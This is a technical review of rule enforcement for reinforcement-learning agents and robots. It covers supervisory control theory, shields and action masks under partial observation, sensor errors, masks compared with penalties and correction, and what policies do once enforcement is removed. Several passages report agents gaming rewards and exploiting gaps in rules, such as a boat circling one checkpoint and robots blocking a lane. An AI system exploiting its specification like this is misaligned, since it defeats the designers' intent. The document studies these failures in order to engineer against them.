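Control theorists worked out exactly when partial information is enough to enforce a rule long before anyone shielded learning agents. In supervisory control theory, a system G produces sequences of events, and a supervisor can forbid some of these events but may not see all of them. Let L(G) be the set of all physically possible sequences and K the set of legal ones, where every beginning of a legal sequence is also legal. Let P(s) be the sequence s with the events the supervisor cannot see removed.

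Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, give two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a supervisor to allow exactly K. K must be controllable, meaning that an event the supervisor cannot forbid never turns a legal sequence into an illegal one. K must also be observable, a condition from Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). For all legal sequences s and s′ and every event σ:

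if P(s) = P(s′), sσ is in K and s′σ is in L(G), then s′σ is in K

If two histories look the same to the agent, an event that is possible after both must be legal after both or after neither. The lane with the blocked view fails this test because "go" is legal only if the crossing behind the pallet is free, and the agent cannot see whether it is.

When K is not observable, an engineer can look for a stricter rule that is, but there may be no single best one. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013) explain in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* that combining two observable rules can produce an unobservable one. Suppose a site controller can lock the far entrance to the crossing but has no sensor there. It can lock the entrance and let our robot go, or leave the entrance open and hold our robot back. It cannot allow both behaviours, with our robot going only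 if nobody has entered, because it cannot detect whether anyone has.

A stricter condition called normality does have a single most permissive solution, but the supervisor can never forbid an event it cannot see. Ramadge and Wonham apply it to two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections, where no detector registers the move from section 1 to section 2. The supervisor therefore cannot use the stoplight before section 2. There is no light before section 3, so a vehicle that leaves the station may continue into section 3. The following vehicle has to stay at the station until the one ahead has reached section 4.

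### When no local supervisor knows enough

Suppose a gate opens to release the next robot into the crossing unless either of two controllers holds it shut. Controller 1 has a sensor at the west exit and controller 2 has one at the east exit.

| What the previous robot did | Controller 1 sees | Controller 2 sees | May the gate open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left by the west exit | the robot | nothing | yes |
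| Left by the east exit | nothing | the robot | yes |
| Stalled on the crossing | nothing | nothing | no |

If the robot stalls, controller 1 cannot rule out that it left by the east exit, and controller 2 cannot rule out that it left by the west exit. If either controller kept the gate closed whenever its own sensor detected nothing, it would also block legal openings. The controllers could identify a stall by combining their observations, because the robot must have stalled if neither sensor detects it. The example has the same structure as one in Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016), *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*.

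The general condition is co-observability, which Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, introduced for local controllers that must jointly enforce a global rule. Suppose an event σ is possible but illegal after a legal sequence s. Then there must be at least one supervisor i that can forbid σ and for which

no legal sequence s′ with P_i(s′) = P_i(s) has s′σ in K

At least one supervisor that can stop the event must therefore be certain that it is illegal. Local supervisors can enforce exactly K if and only if K is controllable and co-observable.

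Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, show how to check co-observability for two supervisors in polynomial time. Their test searches an automaton that combines three copies of the legal behaviour with one copy of the system. If the automaton for the legal behaviour has 10 states and the one for the system has 20, the combined automaton has 10³ × 20 + 1 = 20,001 states. They also report that no polynomial-time algorithm can produce the supervisors in general.

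Either of two simple changes would fix the gate. The controllers could share their observations. Komenda and Masopust note in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* that some problems have no solution without such communication. Alternatively, the gate could stay shut unless a controller opens it. Each controller would open it when its own sensor detected the robot leaving, so the gate would stay shut after a stall.

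Fewer such arrangements are possible for a robot's own decision to go, because only that robot's mask can forbid it. Co-observability then requires the robot to recognise from its own history when going is illegal. A better-informed teammate can share its information, or adapt its own actions so that the robot doesn't need it.

### Computing each mask from a local history

Melcer and colleagues use this second possibility in their 2024 shields for teams whose members see different things:

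1. Compute a central shield that uses the full state.
2. For each state, split the safe joint actions into one set per agent, as in the right-of-way method.
3. For each agent and observation, overlap that agent's sets across all states in which it might receive the observation.
4. If any overlap is empty, choose different splits and try again.

Whether the method succeeds can depend on the split. In one example, two agents each choose between two actions, a0 and a1. They must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the split makes agent 1 always choose a0, agent 2 has to choose a0 in one state and a1 in the other, so the overlap between its allowed actions is empty. If the split instead makes agent 2 always choose a0, agent 1 can choose a0 or a1 depending on the state, and both masks work.

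Two possible splits in each of 40 states already give about a trillion combinations, so Melcer and colleagues use a SAT solver to find one that leaves no mask empty. No algorithm can solve the general problem in every case. Their algorithm always finishes, but it may report failure even though a shield exists.

In the hardest test, agents had to move at every step and could see only adjacent squares. Each had a flashlight that revealed the other agent up to five squares away. It worked for one step and then needed time to recharge. The table shows mean returns over ten training runs.

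| Grid and recharge time | Local masks, no memory | Local masks, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6, 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10, 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 × 10, 3 steps | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |

Memory helped because an agent that has just seen its teammate knows that some moves will stay safe for a short time after the light goes out. This knowledge soon becomes useless, because the teammate could be in more places with each step. On an open grid, a robot that can stay put or move one cell per step could be in any of 5 cells one step after the last sighting, any of 13 after two steps and any of 25 after three. On the small grid, agents with local masks still earned much less reward than agents with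 a central shield, which requires them to communicate. On the large grid, local masks with memory did better than the central shield, although the shield's results varied widely between runs.

Yang and Yoshida have each agent track every state of the global shield that fits its own history and permit only the actions allowed in all of those states. In their most extreme example, two agents see nothing useful. A mask that depends only on the current observation cannot help them, because the observation never changes. But both agents know the same timetable of safe positions, so each can find its permitted action by counting steps. Both reach their targets this way, with a calculated collision probability of zero.

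They also tested agents that chose at random among the permitted actions on 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles. Without a shield, two agents collided in 73 percent of runs. With the least restrictive shield, there were no collisions, and both agents reached their targets in 93 percent of runs if they could see two cells away and in 91 percent if they could see one. When they could not see at all, both reached their targets in only 30 percent of runs, and in 33 percent the shield could no longer find an action guaranteed to be safe. With three agents, this happened in 2 percent of runs if they could see two cells away and in 41 percent if they could see one.

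### When the sensor is wrong

All these methods assume that the model correctly lists what a robot may observe in each state. Suppose instead that a sensor reads an occupied crossing as free 2 percent of the time, and that the robot goes whenever its rule permits. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful entry in 100 occupied encounters is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The robot never violates its constraint, because C(free) permits "go" and the robot did observe a free crossing.

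Adding the error to the model makes the robot too cautious. After every "free" reading, the crossing might still be occupied, so the occupied state stays in B and the overlap excludes "go". The robot never enters wrongly because it never crosses at all. B records only which states are possible, so an error rate of one in a billion has the same effect as one of 2 percent.

If the model leaves out the error, a wrong reading can remove the true state from B, and later readings may then contradict the model and leave B empty. By the usual convention, the intersection of no sets contains every action, so software that doesn't check for an empty B would permit everything when the robot has the least information. Using a default action when B is empty is safer.

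#### Wider margins

A margin works well if the error has a known limit. In the braking example, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop. If its distance sensor is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, the robot is safe as long as the measured distance is at least 2.3 metres. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the sensor overestimates the distance by more than 0.3 metres in about 0.13 percent of measurements. Over 100 measurements, the chance of at least one such error is about 13 percent.

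Margins can also compensate for a short field of view. In another test by Melcer and colleagues, agents could see each other only within two squares, but agents farther apart could not collide in one step. Every state with an unseen teammate therefore permitted the same actions, so limiting agents to the actions permitted in all of those states ruled out nothing extra. A margin doesn't help if the sensor misses the other robot altogether.

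#### Shared and repeated observations

A second source of information can catch such misses. The robot might take two readings and go only if both show a free crossing, or combine one reading with a radio warning from the robot on the crossing.

| Information the robot uses | Wrongful entry per occupied encounter | At least one in 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 2% | 87% |
| Two readings with independent errors | 0.04% | 4% |
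| Two readings, a quarter of errors shared | 0.52% | 41% |
| One reading and a warning that fails 1% of the time | 0.02% | 2% |

The third row shows how much depends on the readings having independent errors. Dust on the lens can spoil both readings at once, and taking more readings through the same lens doesn't fix this.

The radio is safer still if the robot crosses only after receiving a message that the crossing is free. A lost message then causes a delay instead of a collision, just as the gate was safer when it stayed shut by default. But the message has to come from something that can see the whole crossing, because a forklift without a radio sends no warning.

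#### Limits on probability

An engineer who knows the error rates can replace the set B with probabilities and permit "go" when the crossing is sufficiently unlikely to be occupied. Suppose it is occupied half the time and a free crossing always reads as free. After one "free" reading, the probability that it is occupied is

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.02

With a limit of 1 percent, the robot must wait for another reading. If the second reading also shows a free crossing and its error is independent of the first, the probability that the crossing is occupied falls to 0.04 percent and the robot may go. On a busy day, when the crossing is occupied 90 percent of the time, the probability is 15 percent after one reading and 0.36 percent after two. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate estimates of both the traffic and the sensor's error rate.

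As with the risk thresholds for masks, the total risk still grows with each entry. At a risk of 1 percent per entry, the chance of at least one wrongful entry in 100 is 63 percent. To keep the total below 1 percent, the engineer has to set the limit at about 0.01 percent per entry, which requires three independent "free" readings on both ordinary and busy days.

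## Experiments that combine or compare the modes

An engineer can combine methods of enforcing the same rule, for example by masking forbidden actions at most steps and penalising them at the rest. Soulé and colleagues have built two systems that train teams under such rules. The earlier one, PRAHOM (Partial Relations with Agent History and Organization Model), only masks actions, while the later one, MOISE+MARL, also uses penalties and bonuses.

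### Tying an agent to a role

In PRAHOM, a designer lists the observations and actions that belong to each role, and the software prevents an agent from taking the actions of other roles. In an example from Soulé and colleagues, a follower that observes "order received" may either apply the order or do nothing, written here as C(order received) = {apply order, do nothing}. At each step the software works out the permitted actions from the history so far and the agent chooses one of them, so PRAHOM uses restricted sampling.

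They tested PRAHOM with PPO in four simulated environments:

- Pistonball, where a row of pistons moves a ball from right to left
- a predator-prey game, where a leader directs predators that chase faster prey
- Knights Archers Zombies, where two types of fighter hold off zombies
- a drone swarm from the CAGE cyber-defence challenge, where agents on networked drones fight malware

Each team trained without constraints, with partial constraints, and with hand-written policies that served as a reference. The table compares how long the teams took to reach a set level of reward. Stability is the average performance across varied versions of the environment, divided by the best performance.

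| Environment | Time without constraints ÷ time with partial ones | Time with partial constraints ÷ time with hand-written policies | Stability with partial constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistonball | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| Predator-prey | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| Knights Archers Zombies | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.71 |
| Drone swarm | 12.0 | 3.3 | 0.36 |

The unconstrained drone team needed twelve times as long as the partially constrained team. But the constraints contained the designers' knowledge of how to play well, so the ratios reflect the quality of that advice as much as the effect of masking. A penalty based on the same advice might also have sped up learning, but the experiment didn't test this.

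Agents that reach a set reward sooner don't necessarily end with a higher one. Soulé and colleagues note that unconstrained agents may eventually do better, because their policies can fit the task more closely than a designer's rules. They also warn that constraints may rule out every policy that reaches the required reward.

The researchers did not intend the trained agents to be the final product. In the drone task, they looked for useful patterns in the agents' behaviour and found, for instance, that an agent near a suspicious drone tended to switch off its communication and turn it on again later. They used such patterns to write a simple decision tree, which an engineer can inspect much more easily than a neural network. The tree scored about −2000, close to the top five results in the challenge.

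### Masks, penalties and bonuses together

MOISE+MARL takes its roles from MOISE+, an existing model that describes a team of agents as an organisation with roles, missions, permissions and obligations. Soulé and colleagues connect this model to training through three functions:

- The role action guide gives the permitted actions for each history and latest observation, along with a number from 0 to 1 called the constraint hardness.
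- The role reward guide subtracts a penalty when the agent chooses an action outside the permitted set.
- The goal reward guide adds a bonus when the agent's history contains a sequence typical of reaching a goal.

The software multiplies each mission's bonus by 1 / (1 − p + ε), where p is 1 for an obligation and 0 for a permission, and ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.01, this factor is 100 for an obligation and 0.99 for a permission. An obligation is therefore a very large incentive that the agent can still ignore.

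#### Role rules as patterns

Listing every history to which a rule applies would take far too long, so designers can describe sets of histories with trajectory patterns. A pattern is a sequence of observation-action pairs, each with a minimum and maximum number of repetitions. The rule against waiting twice in the lane could use the pattern

[any, any](0, \*) [lane, wait](1, 1)

This matches any history that ends with one wait in the lane. The asterisk means there is no upper limit. The designer then adds the latest observation, "crossing free", and the permitted action, "go", with a hardness of 1.

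If the latest observation is "crossing occupied", the designer has no action to specify. Patterns therefore don't replace the backward computation that finds such dead ends.

*MOISE+MARL* also lets users write a role rule as a short script, according to its code documentation. In the documentation's skeleton examples, the script returns a single action, which would leave the agent no choice in that situation. The documentation does not name separate modes for correction, penalties and restricted sampling. Soulé and colleagues say the software applies action masks and modifies rewards at every step, so it appears to combine restricted sampling with penalties.

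### What a hardness of 0.9 means

At each step, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the hardness h, the agent must choose a permitted action. Otherwise it may choose any action. If f is the probability that the policy picks a forbidden action when it is free to do so, then

probability of a violation per step = (1 − h) · f

Suppose f is 10 percent, the rule applies at every step, and the draws are independent.

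| Hardness | Violation per step | At least one violation in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A hardness of 0.9 prevents nine in ten violations, but a violation within 100 steps is still more likely than not. The untrained robot picks "go" at the occupied crossing six times in ten, so it would have a 27 percent chance of at least one violation in the first five times it sees the crossing occupied.

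In a simulator, partial hardness could have an advantage over a strict mask, which gives the robot no signal about forbidden actions. With a hardness of 0.9, the robot sometimes drives into an occupied crossing, receives the penalty and can learn from it. Soulé and colleagues give violation rates only for hardness 0 and 1, so it is an open question whether this produces policies that comply on their own.

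#### A reversed formula

The rule above follows the paper's prose. Soulé and colleagues' value formula in the conference proceedings reverses the two cases, letting the agent choose from all actions when the random number is below the hardness and from the permitted set otherwise. Taken literally, a hardness of 1 would switch the mask off, and a hardness of 0.9 would allow a violation in 9 percent of steps in the example above. The prose is almost certainly right, because the experiments had no violations at hardness 1.

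The prose and the formula also disagree about the penalty, and here the experiments don't settle the matter.

| Weight of the penalty | Hardness 0 | Hardness 0.9 | Hardness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the prose (h) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| According to the formula (1 − h) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the prose version, a hardness of 0 removes both the mask and the penalty, so the role rule has no effect. If the weight in the formula is correct, a hardness of 0 removes the mask but applies the full penalty. At hardness 1 the difference doesn't matter, because a masked agent never chooses an action that would incur the penalty.

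### Results in four environments

Soulé and colleagues tested MOISE+MARL on a predator-prey game, the cooking game Overcooked-AI, a warehouse simulation and a cyber-defence simulation. The roles included chef, assistant and server in Overcooked-AI, and transporter and inventory manager in the warehouse. For each environment, they first trained agents without roles or goals using four standard multi-agent algorithms, including MAPPO. They then used the algorithm with the highest reward to train agents again with roles and goals at hardness 1. In three of the environments, they also trained agents with roles but no goals.

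| Environment | Violations, without and with roles and goals | Reward without either | Reward with roles only | Reward with roles and goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 12.3%, 0% | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 |
| Overcooked-AI | 7.1%, 0% | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 |
| Warehouse | 7.8%, 0% | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 |
| Cyber-defence | 12.2%, 0% | 162.4 | – | 188.9 |

The zero violation counts confirm that the software works, but they don't measure what the agents learned, because with a strict mask an agent that picked permitted actions at random would also have no violations. The designers had also written rules for every observation the agents could receive, which Soulé and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias.

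A mask cannot raise the best achievable reward, because any policy an agent can follow under the mask is also available without it. The rise in reward therefore means that the unconstrained agents had not reached the best policy, and that the roles and goals helped the constrained agents get closer to it.

Most of the gain seems to come from the goals. Roles alone produced 18 percent of the total gain in the predator-prey game, 2 percent in the kitchen and 43 percent in the warehouse. In the first two environments, the gain from roles was well below the standard deviation of the reward between episodes (21.5 and 15.6 without roles or goals). This comparison assumes that the reported rewards exclude the goal bonuses. They seem to, since Soulé and colleagues define the measure as success at the environment's own goals.

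The effect of the penalty remains unclear. At hardness 0, agents broke the rules in 7.1 percent of cases in the kitchen and 7.8 percent in the warehouse, the same rates to one decimal place as agents without roles or goals. This match is expected if no penalty applied at hardness 0, as the paper's prose implies, but would be surprising if the full penalty applied, as its formula implies. Even without a penalty, goal bonuses should have changed the agents' behaviour at least slightly, so the hardness-0 figures may simply be those of the unconstrained agents.

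*MAMAD*, short for MOISE+MARL Assisted MAS (multi-agent system) Design, is a complete engineering method built around this system. *Assisting Multi-Agent System Design with MOISE+ and MARL* presents design as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the team should earn as much reward as possible while respecting its roles and goals. The method's four activities are modelling the environment, training under the constraints, analysing the resulting behaviour and deploying the result in the real world. The PRAHOM work, by contrast, ended with engineers writing the agents by hand. Systems designed with MAMAD reportedly performed as expected, met the design requirements and took less manual work. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the mask, the penalty or the bonuses contributed.

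### Replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks

The most direct comparison of correction and restricted sampling is a benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, in which a single agent balanced a pendulum or stabilised a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane. They trained agents with TD3, soft actor-critic, deep Q-learning, and discrete and continuous versions of PPO, running each configuration ten times. All the methods used the same controlled invariant set to decide which actions were safe, so differences in the results came from how each method enforced the rule.

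None of the agents with enforcement broke the safety rule. Ordinary agents broke it during training and kept breaking it after their rewards levelled off. On the quadrotor, which showed the differences most clearly, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and required intervention much less often than projection did.

Projection's weakness in such tasks is that it puts the agent at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain at the next step. For example, if a robot approaches an occupied crossing at the highest speed from which it can still stop, its only safe action is to brake fully. A few unsafe proposals in a row can quickly shrink the set of permitted actions. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, so the software needed a fallback.

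The mask was at a disadvantage because it could represent only some sets of permitted actions. It shrank the agent's full range of actions to a smaller box with the same centre. If speeds range from 0 to 1 and the safe ones from 0.2 to 0.9, the largest such box runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and the agent loses the safe speeds between 0.8 and 0.9. If only speeds up to 0.4 are safe, no suitable box exists, because the centre of the full range, 0.5, is unsafe. The closer-fitting masks of Stolz and colleagues later roughly matched or beat random replacement, so the ranking in this benchmark probably reflects the simple mask more than masking in general.

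The survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes earlier comparisons in driving, which also gave mixed results. Brosowsky and colleagues found that agents converged slightly faster with a mask than with projection. Wang found that an agent with a mask reached the goal less often than one with projection, but the masked agent could choose from only three actions, while the other agent had a continuous range.

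The benchmark also tested what the training software should record after a correction. Adding a penalty for each unsafe proposal worked best with both replacement and projection, even when the penalty was constant. With this penalty, corrected agents received more reward than the average unconstrained agent and needed the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action helped under projection but hurt under replacement, perhaps because a random replacement is often an action the policy would rarely choose. This effect was strongest with PPO, an on-policy algorithm.

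In this benchmark, combining correction with a penalty did better than correction alone. Krasowski and colleagues caution that a penalty may need more careful tuning elsewhere and call for comparisons on more complex tasks.

### A mask against a restraining bolt

A restraining bolt is a component that gives an agent additional reward depending on whether it follows a rule. Like a penalty, the bolt can make violations unattractive but cannot prevent them. In *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues compared a restraining bolt with a mask for rules that depend on the past.

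Their mask has one formula for each action, and the agent may take the action only if the formula is true of the history so far. With Y for "at the previous step", the formula for waiting in the lane example is

¬Y(lane ∧ wait)

A formula can state, for example, that the robot may wait unless it waited in the lane at the previous step. To evaluate such a formula, the software needs only the current observation and the previous truth value of each part of the formula, however long the history is. A formula with four parts has at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations of truth values, compared with the 65,536 states that a shield's automaton may need for a formula of length 4.

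This saving requires the designer to work out what shield synthesis would otherwise compute. In the hot-water tank example, the designer must know the limit of 93 litres and write it into the formula for opening the valve. Varricchione and colleagues prove that masks of this kind can express anything a shield can, given the same information. They also prove that the mask leaves the best compliant policy available to the agent, as long as at least one action is always permitted.

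In the comparison, a robot served drinks and snacks to four guests on a 5 × 5 grid. It was not allowed to serve alcohol to children or to give any guest more than one drink or one snack. Each agent trained ten times, for 4,000 episodes each time. The masked agent learned to complete all four deliveries sooner and earned more reward. The agent with the restraining bolt had a median of 164.5 violations, presumably per training run, or about one in every 24 episodes. A larger reward for following the rule might have reduced this number.

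The robot could not distinguish children from adults and kept no record of whom it had served. The mask had separate inputs for this information, so it meets the definition of an observable policy constraint only if the software that supplies those inputs is deployed with the robot.

In a second experiment, a mask made up for a badly designed reward. A boat is supposed to sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. It loses 1 point per step and gains 3 whenever it reaches a checkpoint from the correct side. By moving back and forth over one checkpoint, it can earn a net point every two steps without ever completing a lap. An ordinary Q-learning agent learned to do this and scored 0 for progress around the track. The mask allowed each direction of travel only after certain checkpoints. For example, the boat could move west only if the last checkpoint it had passed was the southern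 or eastern one. With the mask, the agent learned to sail correct laps.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have compared correction, penalties and restricted sampling on the same multi-agent task. Oesterle compared the effectiveness and fairness of restrictions and reward shaping in multi-agent systems, but did not include correction.

| Experiment | Agents | Correction | Penalty or reward for compliance, without correction | Restricted sampling |
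|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Ontañón (strategy game) | one | no | yes | yes |
| Krasowski and colleagues | one | yes | no | yes |
| Varricchione and colleagues | one | no | yes | yes |
| Oesterle | several | no | yes | yes |
| Soulé and colleagues (MOISE+MARL) | several | no | unclear | yes |

Results from single agents may not hold for teams. Suppose ten robots all face occupied crossings and each has the actions "go", "wait" and "turn". If a safeguard replaces every "go" with "wait", the team has 59,049 possible joint proposals but can execute only 1,024 joint actions. A centralised critic that receives the proposals has to learn that many of them produce the same executed action. With a mask, it would receive only the 1,024 permitted combinations. Correction might therefore perform worse relative to masking in a large team than it did on a quadrotor.

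A fair test would train the same team separately under each method, with the same sets of permitted actions, several penalty sizes and more than one replacement rule. Researchers could already run part of it in MOISE+MARL, where a designer can link a role to an action guide or a reward guide. Training one team with only the mask and another with only the penalty, both without goal bonuses, would also show what the penalty contributes.

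## Incomplete rules, duties to act, and removal of the enforcement

Even if every robot stays within its permitted set, the rule may not achieve what its author wanted. The narrow-lane rule is meant to keep traffic moving, but it only forbids waiting twice in a row. Suppose the robots have a fourth action, shuffle, which moves them a centimetre forwards or backwards. A robot that alternates between wait and shuffle obeys the rule and can block the lane indefinitely.

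A robot may well learn to block the lane, because doing so can give it a higher discounted reward. Suppose each robot receives its own reward of 10 for crossing, the discount factor is 0.95, and the crossing stays occupied for ten steps. A robot already in the lane crosses next, which is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰ = 5.99. A robot that stays on the open floor lets others go ahead and crosses four steps later, which is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁴ = 4.88.

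The engineer wrote the rule because robots gained by stopping in the lane. The rule removed one way of stopping there but left the gain in place, and a learning algorithm compares compliant policies only by their return. If three workarounds earn a higher return than the behaviour the engineer wants, ruling out the best one leads the robot to the next best, so the engineer has to rule out all three.

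A badly designed reward has the same kind of gap. Varricchione and colleagues report that their boat collected points by moving back and forth over one checkpoint, which they describe as reward gaming. Their mask solved the problem, but they wrote it knowing how the boat exploited the reward.

A rule can also leave a gap by defining an action too narrowly. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* discusses a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its test for "send" covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. A rule against "go" at an occupied crossing does not stop a long robot from turning in front of the crossing and swinging its tail across it.

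### What a wider rule costs

One way to address an incomplete rule is to widen it. Schneider points out that a stricter prohibition still enforces the original one but may also rule out harmless behaviour. In the extreme case, it forbids everything.

If the engineer forbids shuffle in the lane, the lane has a dead end again. On a site where the crossing can stay occupied for several steps, the backward computation then keeps every robot out of the lane. A limit of 12 steps in the lane would keep it usable if the crossing always clears within that time, but a robot could still block the lane for up to 12 steps.

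Adding rules is simpler for a program that a monitor can halt than for a robot. Schneider notes that two such monitors running together enforce both of their rules. For a robot, two rules may have no permitted action in common, so each new rule requires another search for dead ends.

Schneider recommends testing a formal rule before relying on it, for example by deriving its consequences or running it in different scenarios. Training a robot under the rule in a simulator is a demanding version of this test, because the robot will tend to find gaps that increase its reward. This training cannot reveal gaps that exist only in the real warehouse, such as a blind spot the simulator omits.

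### Duties that no prohibition can express

Suppose two robots stand at a free crossing, and each waits for the other to go. Waiting is permitted, so they can stand there forever without a violation. But they then fail to fulfil the duty of every robot to cross eventually.

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of requirement on a run, meaning the whole sequence of a system's actions:

- A safety property requires that a bad thing never happens. If a run breaks it, some finite opening part of the run already contains the breach, and nothing that follows can repair it.
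- A liveness property requires that a good thing eventually happens. Every finite run can still continue in a way that satisfies it.

The rule against waiting twice in the lane is a safety property, and the duty to cross eventually is a liveness property.

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program and halt it just before it breaks a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, because a monitor has to judge a run from what has happened so far and can reject a bad run only if the breach shows up after finitely many steps. In one of his examples, a seller who has been paid is allowed no operation except providing the service. The monitor can block every other operation, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing.

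Some requirements concern several possible runs, so no monitor can check them from the log of one run. For example, whether a robot's route reveals what it is carrying depends on the routes it would have taken with other parcels.

Engineers can often replace a duty to act with a deadline, such as "cross within 20 steps", which is a safety property. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a limit on a program's steps but not a limit in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program is halted. A robot's deadline is like a limit in seconds, because shutting the robot down will not get it across in time. The monitor has to make the robot go, which is safe only if the crossing is free before the deadline.

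### Monitors that replace and insert actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can also suppress single actions, insert new ones, or do both. A monitor that can do both is an edit automaton. A safeguard that replaces go with wait suppresses one action and inserts another, so it has the powers of an edit automaton. A good monitor must be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule.

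In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove that edit automata can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. The automata can do this by holding actions back. Suppose a stock-control program must eventually record every parcel it removes. The monitor withholds the "remove" command until the program issues "record", and then releases both. If the program never issues "record", the parcel stays on the shelf, so the output satisfies the duty either way.

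This method does not work for a moving robot, which must act at every step and whose next observation depends on what it did. *Edit Automata* defines a stricter standard for such cases, called precise enforcement. If a run obeys the policy, the monitor must let each action through before it processes the next.

Under this standard, no monitor can enforce the duty to cross eventually. After each wait, the robot might still cross later, which would make the run lawful, so the monitor must allow the wait. If the robot never crosses, the monitor will have allowed it to wait forever. A monitor that enforces the duty must therefore sometimes override a robot that would have crossed later on its own.

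#### Making a required action more likely

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, accept some interference of this kind and make its strength adjustable. Their shield works on a finished policy that assigns probabilities to actions. It gives forbidden actions probability zero and counts how often the robot has passed up a required action since last taking it. If the policy gives that action probability p and the robot has passed it up k times, the new probability is

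(p + s·k) / (1 + s·k)

where s is the strength of enforcement. The shield also removes any action whose probability has fallen to a small threshold, so that eventually only the required action remains.

Suppose a robot at a free crossing goes with probability 0.1 and waits with probability 0.9, and the threshold is 0.05.

| | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of go after 2 missed chances | 0.25 | 0.55 |
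| Probability of go after 10 missed chances | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Missed chances after which go is certain | 170 | 34 |

Anand and colleagues prove that the robot fulfils its duty from any state where that is possible. Under further conditions, the engineer can also keep the robot's reward as close as they like to that of the original policy by setting the strength s low enough. The shield requires a list of the states each action can lead to, but not their probabilities. An engineer can raise s while the robot is running, for instance when its battery is low and it must reach a charger.

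Giving both robots at the crossing this shield would be dangerous, because both might go at the same step. The engineer could instead give the duty to the robot with right of way. Once it has left, the other can go without risking a collision with it. If both have to cross repeatedly, they also need a rule for taking turns.

#### Safeguards that bring a robot to a halt

A safeguard can also cause the standstill. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that limit how fast a machine may approach the edge of its safe region. If an obstacle lies directly between a robot and its goal and the policy steers straight ahead, the filter cancels the forward motion. The robot then has no sideways motion to take it around the obstacle, so it stays safe but never reaches the goal.

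They remedy this by tuning the controller and the filter together, judging them by simulated runs. In obstacle-avoidance experiments, this removed such stopping points while the machine stayed within its safe region. The method covers only linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not apply directly to a neural network policy.

### What the policy has learned

A robot that has complied throughout training may behave very differently once an engineer removes the enforcement. With a mask, training changes the score for go at an occupied crossing only through weights that the network also uses for other observations. Without the mask, the untrained robot would go there with probability 0.6. Suppose training leaves the scores for wait and turn unchanged at that observation.

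| Change in the hidden score for go | Probability of go with the mask | Probability of go without the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 3 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Stays the same | 0 | 0.60 |
| Falls by 3 | 0 | 0.07 |

The three robots behave identically at the occupied crossing while the mask is on, so the engineer cannot tell from a log of that behaviour which one they have.

Removing an agent's mask can make its return collapse in an easy game as well as in a difficult one like Craftax. Zabounidis and colleagues also trained agents to walk through a corridor with closed doors. Every agent scored between 0.9 and 1.0 with the mask, but those trained only with a mask scored between 0.1 and 0.3 without it. Their high scores had depended on the mask ruling out useless attempts to open doors.

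#### Tests with the safeguard removed

Correction without a penalty leaves a similar gap, because a forbidden proposal receives the same reward as its replacement. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained policies with a filter, a penalty, both or neither. The penalty grew with how far the proposed action breached the safety condition and how far it was from the filtered action. They measured how often each policy succeeded in 1,000 random environments.

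| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Without the filter, the robot trained with only a filter did worse than the robot that never had one. All four robots lost a point for each collision, but the filter prevented nearly all collisions in training, so the filtered robot probably learned little from that loss.

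The penalty accounts for most of the good results without a filter. Adding the filter to the penalty led to success in only eight more environments out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap widened, with success rates of 91.7 percent for the filter and penalty together and 87.6 percent for the penalty alone. The filter's benefits were clearer during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

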